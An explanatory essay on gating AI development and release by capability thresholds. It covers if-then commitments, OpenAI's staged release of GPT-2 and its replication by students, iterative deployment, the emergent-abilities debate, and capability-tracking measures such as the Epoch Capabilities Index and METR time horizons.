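# Gating AI deployment by capability level: staged release and competitive pressure

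## What it means to gate AI by capability level

Gating by capability level is an approach to AI safety in which a developer lets a model advance only when the protections around it match what it can do. Advancing may mean more training, use inside the company or release to the public. If tests suggest that the model has reached a stated level of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, a rule called a gate requires the developer to hold it at that point until stronger protections are ready.

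The idea entered company policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies along these lines, and four more had joined them by the end of 2025. The text they signed, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, commits them in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

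### From training run to release

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, divides the work roughly into the following stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and keep testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a product, adding components such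 as a chat window, web search or content filters.

A developer can release a model in stages. Staff may use it first, which is called internal deployment, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders may then get access through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases, the weights stay on the company's machines. The developer may instead publish the weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

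A gate can come at any of these points. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, argues for sorting a model into a risk category repeatedly, starting before pretraining. The timing of a gate determines how much the developer knows about the model and how much the gate can still prevent.

| Where the gate stands | What the developer knows by then | What the gate holds back |
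|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | A forecast from the planned computing power, data and design | The training run |
| During pretraining | Test results from intermediate versions, which later work will improve on | The rest of the run |
| After post-training | Test results from the finished model | Use inside the company |
| Before limited access | Experience from internal use | The first outside users |
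| Before general release | Reports of use and misuse from a limited group | Everyone else |
| Before publication of the weights | All of the above | A step that no one can undo |

Early gates can prevent the most harm, but they rely on the weakest evidence. Forecasts based on computing power and data are reasonable for many models, but Caputo and colleagues warn that they work less well for models that specialise in a field such as biology, and for newer models that gain ability by reasoning at length before they answer. Late gates use better evidence, but by then the weights exist and can be stolen, and staff may have used the model for months. OpenAI has responded with two gates. In the 2025 framework that METR quotes, a "High" capability blocks release until the company has sufficient safeguards, while a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, regardless of release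 plans.

A model already in use may also need retesting, because new software tools or new ways of getting around its refusals can make it more dangerous than it was when it was tested. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add filters or withdraw access.

### Thresholds, safeguards and commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers required safeguards. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described one for biology that a model would reach if someone with no expertise and bad intentions could use it to make a working pandemic pathogen. The threshold specifies what the model can do but not how much harm would follow. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which cap the harm itself. A risk threshold might limit, in percentage points,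 how much a system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to do a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but capabilities are easier to test. A risk estimate also requires facts about who might attack and how skilled they are, which Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to gather.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring, limit what users can get out of the model. Others protect the weights from theft, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

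*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary until they are. In its worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get that advice and that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can support the same commitment, because those who think it never will expect little expense beyond the tests.

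The hard part of gating is finding out whether a model has reached the threshold, such as being able to help novices make a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count the weapons each group made. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, but this is slow and expensive. They can also ask the model chemistry and biology questions, and simple tests like these were the usual method in 2024. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but doing well is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest the threshold is near. Caputo and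 colleagues would match the buffer to the likely measurement error and widen it for more dangerous categories. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by model size, user group or function, with time between steps to observe how people use it. It does not require a capability threshold, since developers may move to the next step on a set date or because no problems have been reported. They can also combine staged release with a threshold by limiting a model to selected users because it has crossed that threshold.

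Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A dangerous model therefore adds little marginal risk if a comparable one is already on sale. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent over the previous one, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk would have grown by 63 per cent.

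### Drawing a line across a curve

A speed limit is an everyday example of a threshold. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries*, every 1 per cent increase in mean speed produces a 4 per cent increase in the risk of a fatal crash. That risk doesn't jump at 50 kilometres an hour, so a limit set there is somewhat arbitrary, and a driver at 53 may be fined when one at 49 is not. The limit is still useful because drivers can read it on a sign and police can check it.

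Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls this kind of rule "bumpy" because a gradual change in the input sometimes alters the outcome drastically and sometimes has no effect. His examples come mostly from criminal law, where a little more recklessness can turn manslaughter into murder and add years to a sentence. If lawmakers put a bumpy line slightly in the wrong place, people near it get badly wrong results, whereas the same mistake in a smooth rule would change each result only slightly. AI thresholds have this weakness too, since one of two nearly identical models may go on sale while the other waits for months.

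Kolber also argues that nobody can place a line sensibly without knowing its purpose. If a hundred women stood in order of height, one person might call the top tenth "tall" and another the top 40 per cent. Thresholds that depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" assistance invite the same disagreement. Using several levels, as Anthropic does with its numbered AI Safety Levels, can make each step smaller, but there are still sharp cutoffs between levels.

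People who describe AI as advancing in "levels" often conflate three claims. The strongest is that models suddenly gain some abilities at a certain scale, having lacked them entirely before. Researchers dispute how often this happens. A weaker claim is that the public sees progress in steps because each big training run produces a new model, even where the underlying ability grows smoothly. This is broadly true, but the steps are less distinct than version numbers suggest. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and developers can add both without a new pretraining run. The third claim is that even if ability grows smoothly, people can create levels by agreeing that different rules apply once a model reaches a chosen point.

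Gating needs only the claim about rules. Its supporters don't have to show that AI comes in natural levels, and evidence that AI progress is continuous doesn't refute it. A fixed threshold works whether capability grows gradually or in jumps, provided someone can tell which side of it a model is on. Distinct models are convenient because each gives the developer an obvious time to test. Sudden jumps in capability would, if anything, make gating harder, because a model could pass through the buffer and over the threshold in a single training run, before the safeguards were ready.

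### The objection from competition

The more serious objection is that a developer that waits loses customers to a less cautious competitor while it spends time and money on tests and safeguards. If the competitor's model has the same dangerous ability, waiting has not even kept that ability out of circulation. Because every developer can see this, each expects the others to abandon their gates and has less reason to keep its own. Caputo and colleagues expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest with the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. Governments that treat AI as a strategic contest face a similar choice in dealing with one another. Game theory can model the problem precisely, with two developers each deciding whether to wait.

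The companies concede much of this, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects their statements. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind writes that its framework will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI uses the concept of marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour.

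Competition can weaken a gate even when no developer openly defies it. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies word their thresholds so differently, and rely so much on private tests, that outsiders often cannot compare them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's threshold is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on the additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" line without crossing DeepMind's. A developer can then release sooner under a looser threshold while still claiming commitments much like everyone else's, which puts pressure on its rivals to loosen their own thresholds. As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring, which an oversight body could enforce if governments created one.

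Competition might also lead developers to strengthen safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace piece argues that if developers can build and release powerful models only with strong safeguards in place, they will compete on safeguards, which could create a "race to the top". This assumes that every serious competitor is subject to the gate. If one of them can avoid it, the reward for good safeguards shrinks to whatever customers, staff and regulators are willing to give, and we can learn how much that is only by seeing what happens when a developer actually holds back.

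### Four questions to ask of a gate

Gates that look alike on paper can turn out very differently under this pressure. Four questions bring out the differences.

- What was the gate? A full answer covers the condition, the safeguards and the step that the developer held back. A promise not to release a model is a good deal weaker than a promise not to train it.
- Who judged that the model had reached it? Usually the developer did. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues hold that the public and governments should settle how much risk society bears.
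- What did holding it cost? Delay and lost sales are the obvious items, along with the price of the safeguards. There is also the good the model would have done in the meantime, which Caputo and colleagues think even harder to measure than the risk.
- What did rivals do? They may have waited too, copied the safeguards, or released something comparable. A gate that held while a competitor went ahead is much better evidence than one that no competitor ever put under strain.

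## GPT-2 in 2019 and the reasons for releasing in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and declined to publish it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue coherently for about a page. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but OpenAI documented the release closely, and two students soon tested how long withholding a model could keep others from having one like it.

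### Four models in nine months

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published only a technical paper and a much smaller model. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure that it was right.

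OpenAI publicly released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Early documents give slightly lower counts for these three models. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, as Synced reported in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with AI and security researchers. It therefore staged access by user group as well as by model size.

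OpenAI set no capability threshold for releasing GPT-2. Before the May release, it considered how easily each model produced coherent text, how much work a human still had to do, how soon others would publish something similar and how much demand there was for good uses, but it put no figure on any of these. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, changed its mind. OpenAI alone would judge whether there was reason to withhold the model.

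### What OpenAI learned between the stages

Four outside institutions studied the models in the meantime. Cornell University measured how believable readers found the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use them, the University of Oregon tested them for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting their output. OpenAI built its own detector and watched for misuse.

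In an early study, the Cornell team found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI wrote that this research made it more cautious about releasing language models, and released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This argument from marginal risk overlooks how small increases add up.

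Credible text also does not necessarily cause harm. A reader can find an article believable without changing their mind, and a propagandist who can hire writers cheaply may not need a model. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on selected texts, until it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. They showed that extremists could do this, but not that any had.

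OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but most of the articles it flagged could still be human-written if machine-written text were rare. Suppose that a machine wrote one in every hundred articles on a website, and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model made detection less accurate.

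By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and competent spammers have no reason to disclose their methods. Even if nobody misused the model, the precautions may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, suggested another possibility in *Import AI 375* (2024) when he compared forecasting AI with trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

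### Two students and $50,000

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. In August 2019, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*OpenGPT-2* describes how two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues built a similar model without most of what OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI had disclosed that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students gathered a similar collection from an archive of Reddit posts. They adapted the code of Grover, a comparable model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had held back their own largest versions. They took the tool for converting text into numbers from OpenAI's release of the small models.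 Google provided the computing power, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test sets, the finished model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for almost nine months, but a student project gave the public an equivalent after a little over six. Other organisations could build one sooner. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers chose restraint. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. This restraint delayed public access for a while, but it depended on every capable group agreeing to wait.

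Gokaslan and colleagues reasoned that if two novices could replicate GPT-2, so could plenty of people with worse motives. They chose not to wait because language models were also the best tool for spotting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concluded more pessimistically that a bad actor could have done the same before defenders were ready. The disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from access. OpenAI ended up close to the students' position on detection, since it published the full weights in November partly to help people detect the model's output. Others had released larger models by then, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

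A gate that relies on a model being expensive to copy gets weaker as that cost falls. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. Two students could not afford to copy a leading model today, but several companies could, and they would have a stronger commercial reason to do it quickly.

OpenAI was under little commercial pressure to release GPT-2 quickly in 2019, because it was not selling the model and lost no customers by waiting. The episode is therefore much better evidence about replication than about commercial competition. OpenAI's reputation did suffer. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. The Next Web partly blamed the alarming headlines on OpenAI's own email to journalists, which mixed news of GPT-2 with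 worries about text generators in general.

### The case for going in steps

The usual argument for staged release is that it gains time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that in 2019 OpenAI hoped to use the time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models. A delay achieves little unless somebody does this work, so OpenAI's studies with partners were as important as the delay itself.

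Some people thought society would adapt faster without the delay. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, a 2019 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, compared text generators with Photoshop, which had led people to distrust photographs. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Staged release is a compromise between these positions. People encounter a weaker version first and can learn some scepticism from it, so the stronger version is a smaller jump.

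Developers also learn things from real use that they would not have thought to test for. OpenAI began selling access to its models through an API in 2020, and in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is probably the best argument for staged release, because it rests on experience with paying users rather than on a forecast. It implies that a first stage limited to a few friendly testers will miss much of what wider use would reveal.

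OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. Researchers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board", which would decide who gets a model early and protect auditors from losing their access.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later made these arguments the basis of a general policy called iterative deployment, under which it releases a system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. With GPT-2 in 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had a finished model and released weaker versions of it first. Iterative deployment does not itself require a public wait between one system and the next.

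OpenAI explained its reasoning in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, to arrive at a single moment, when systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a developer can learn little about AGI from current models and can only practice for it by treating them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, experience with the current model is the best preparation for the next, and a developer that holds a model back also loses information about safety.

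Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and rejected this account. Nolan quotes him as writing that "none of it" depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. In his view, OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so GPT-2 already was iterative deployment. He feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that the company would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

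The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. They discuss fake news, spam and impersonation, all of which GPT-2 might have made easier immediately, and don't mention a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI's version has some basis, since it presented the release as a test case for the developers of more powerful models. That is a sort of rehearsal, but it is compatible with concern about GPT-2 itself.

"Continuous" is also ambiguous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by the term. Progress could be smooth and still too fast for anyone to learn from one model before the next arrived.

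### Rivals, leaks and the first bad step

Competitors learn from each release what they can build and what customers want. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In an essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI acknowledged that deployment might accelerate "an unsafe race" and promised to change its plans significantly if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. It defended deployment by arguing that people and institutions need direct experience of these systems to adapt to and regulate them. That is reasonable, but OpenAI did not say how it would determine that the harms outweighed the benefits, so its promise is much looser than an if-then commitment. Keeping the weights private does not remove the competitive pressure, because GPT-2's paper and samples were enough to prompt other groups to start work.

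Another objection is that nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI published weights at every stage of GPT-2, so what it learned from the 355-million-parameter model could affect its decision about the next one but could not undo that release. A developer can avoid this problem by staging access and keeping the weights on its own machines. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels.

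| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
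| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release fits awkwardly into this scale because it moves a model from one level to another. GPT-2 began as a staged release and is now downloadable. A developer can reverse a hosted or API release only while it controls the weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

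Closed access also leaves more power with a few large companies and makes outside research harder. Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, and that large companies did so most. She suggests that powerful models may need more safeguards, but also that more large companies could by then build such models and keep them closed. It is unclear from the trend how much of the restriction was for safety.

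Developers can also learn from a first mistake only if it is small enough to recover from. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. OpenAI answered this concern in 2025 by saying that it could test riskier systems in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Anthropic limited access in this way in 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. That July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model had revealed failures its tests had missed, and that it had paused access, added safeguards and then restored access. A small first step limits the damage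 from ordinary misuse, but it gives less protection against theft of the weights or against a model that can cause serious harm from inside the company.

Lessons from one model also don't always carry over to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be so similar to their predecessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that there can be important "phase changes" between models, after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. In that case, a developer that waits to see harm before responding would act too late, even if every earlier release had gone well.

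## Whether AI abilities arrive in steps

Developers who release models gradually expect to learn about the next model from the last one, which is harder if models gain dangerous abilities suddenly. Between 2022 and 2024, AI researchers argued about "emergent abilities", which larger models have and small ones seem to lack entirely. The models they studied are long out of date, but the argument applies to current models too, and it explains how steady improvement can produce sudden results.

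*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, which it defines as abilities that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

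Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a vocabulary test called Word in Context, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had proposed, after training with about eight times as much computation. This should worry anyone who gates deployment by capability, because a developer can test a model for an ability, find nothing, and then find it in the next model. Size alone is a poor warning sign, since Wei and colleagues expected better training data to bring the same abilities to smaller models.

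### Ten steps and one score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If a test gives a point only when every token is right, small, steady gains in accuracy on each token can look like a sudden gain in ability.

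Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the whole task with probability p to the tenth power, which stays low until p is fairly high and then rises steeply. The rise is steeper for longer tasks.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 10 right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
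| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Reliability on a single step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while success on the ten-step task rises more than eightfold. On the 50-step task, the model looks useless until its reliability on each step is almost perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's errors are not independent, but their formula still produces curves much like the published ones.

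"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers measure it. The researchers asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the same answers showed smooth improvement with model size. They also set more questions, because a test of a hundred questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

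Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on it. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option as most likely and no marks otherwise. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

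Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and found that models' prediction error on several tasks fell while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete because it did not let anyone predict when scores would rise sharply.

### Which curve matters for harm

The harm from an attack that needs ten steps can rise steeply even if the underlying skill improves smoothly, because the attack fails if any one step fails. A teacher, by contrast, can give credit for nine correct digits out of ten. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed", but that does not follow for dangerous ones.

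Other harms follow the smooth curve more closely. Each spam message can succeed or fail separately, so a slightly better model does slightly more damage. Expert attackers can also do the hardest steps of a task themselves. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time. If an expert does three of the steps without error, the chance of success rises to 48 per cent. Experts can therefore do harm with a weaker model than novices would need.

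A developer needs to measure both success on the whole task and reliability on the separate steps. The threshold should depend on the whole task, because completing it causes the harm, but step reliability gives earlier warning. A team that sees step reliability rise from 0.80 to 0.90 can roughly estimate success on the whole task when it reaches 0.95. To do this for a real attack, the team has to know the steps and be able to test each one safely, which is much harder with pathogens than with arithmetic.

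Scores on whole tasks can still rise very quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, and measures the share of results that are good enough. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

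### Abilities that stay flat, then climb

Some bends in the curve remain even when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. They compared the models by prediction error during pretraining (loss) instead of by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size.

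Scores improved steadily as the error fell on eight of 12 sets of questions. The other four sets, general exams and mathematical word problems in both English and Chinese, were harder. The models did no better than guessing on these until their error fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer, which can rise smoothly even while a model still picks the wrong one. This probability also stayed flat until the error fell to about 2.2.

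A second smooth measure, the Brier score, is harder to interpret. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives each option. LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used this measure. In the newer experiment, the score improved even before the error reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues do not count all of this improvement as progress on the task. A model that is confidently wrong can improve its Brier score by spreading its probabilities evenly over the four options, without knowing any more answers.

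In these results, test scores stay flat and then climb gradually rather than jump. A developer who watches only the scores gets no warning during the flat period, but has some time to act once they start to rise. Prediction error could give earlier warning if the developer knew the level at which an ability appears, but people usually learn that level from a model that already has the ability. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so developers who train on different text or divide it differently cannot compare their figures directly.

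Researchers have not settled whether AI abilities arrive in steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on both the mathematical form of the measure and what a score means for mastery of the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some researchers have turned to forecasting, and *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) seeks to use a small model to predict how well a large one will reason.

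### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Old and new models rarely have scores on the same tests, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

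The record score on this index has mostly risen gradually, with one clear break. Before September 2024, it rose by about 6 points a year. OpenAI then introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the rate increased to about 14 points a year. One of them, o1-mini, beat the previous record by more than 6 points, and three months later the full o1 added another 6. Over the next year and a half, no new record beat the last by much more than 3 points.

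In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's trend put the expected score for that week at about 168, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range and about five months ahead of trend. One score is not enough to tell whether progress is speeding up or Fable 5.2 is just an unusually good model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2's score within days.

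Scores can rise steadily on the index while jumping suddenly on a single test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent about half a year later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models are only about 12 points apart on the index.

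The single figure also doesn't show differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. High test scores also do not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A gate for biological weapons or cyberattacks therefore needs a measure of that particular ability.

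### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks much faster than the person.

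A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is set at 1 for simplicity, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon may be the relevant one for an attacker who can try again, but an attacker with a single chance needs reliability closer to 99 per cent.

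The time horizon has grown exponentially. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that it had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to that point, without any very large jumps. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

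METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to measure improving AI abilities. In January 2026, its collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI abilities as getting harder to measure.

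Progress is also less impressive on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A smooth curve for software tasks is therefore weak evidence about abilities that depend on judgement.

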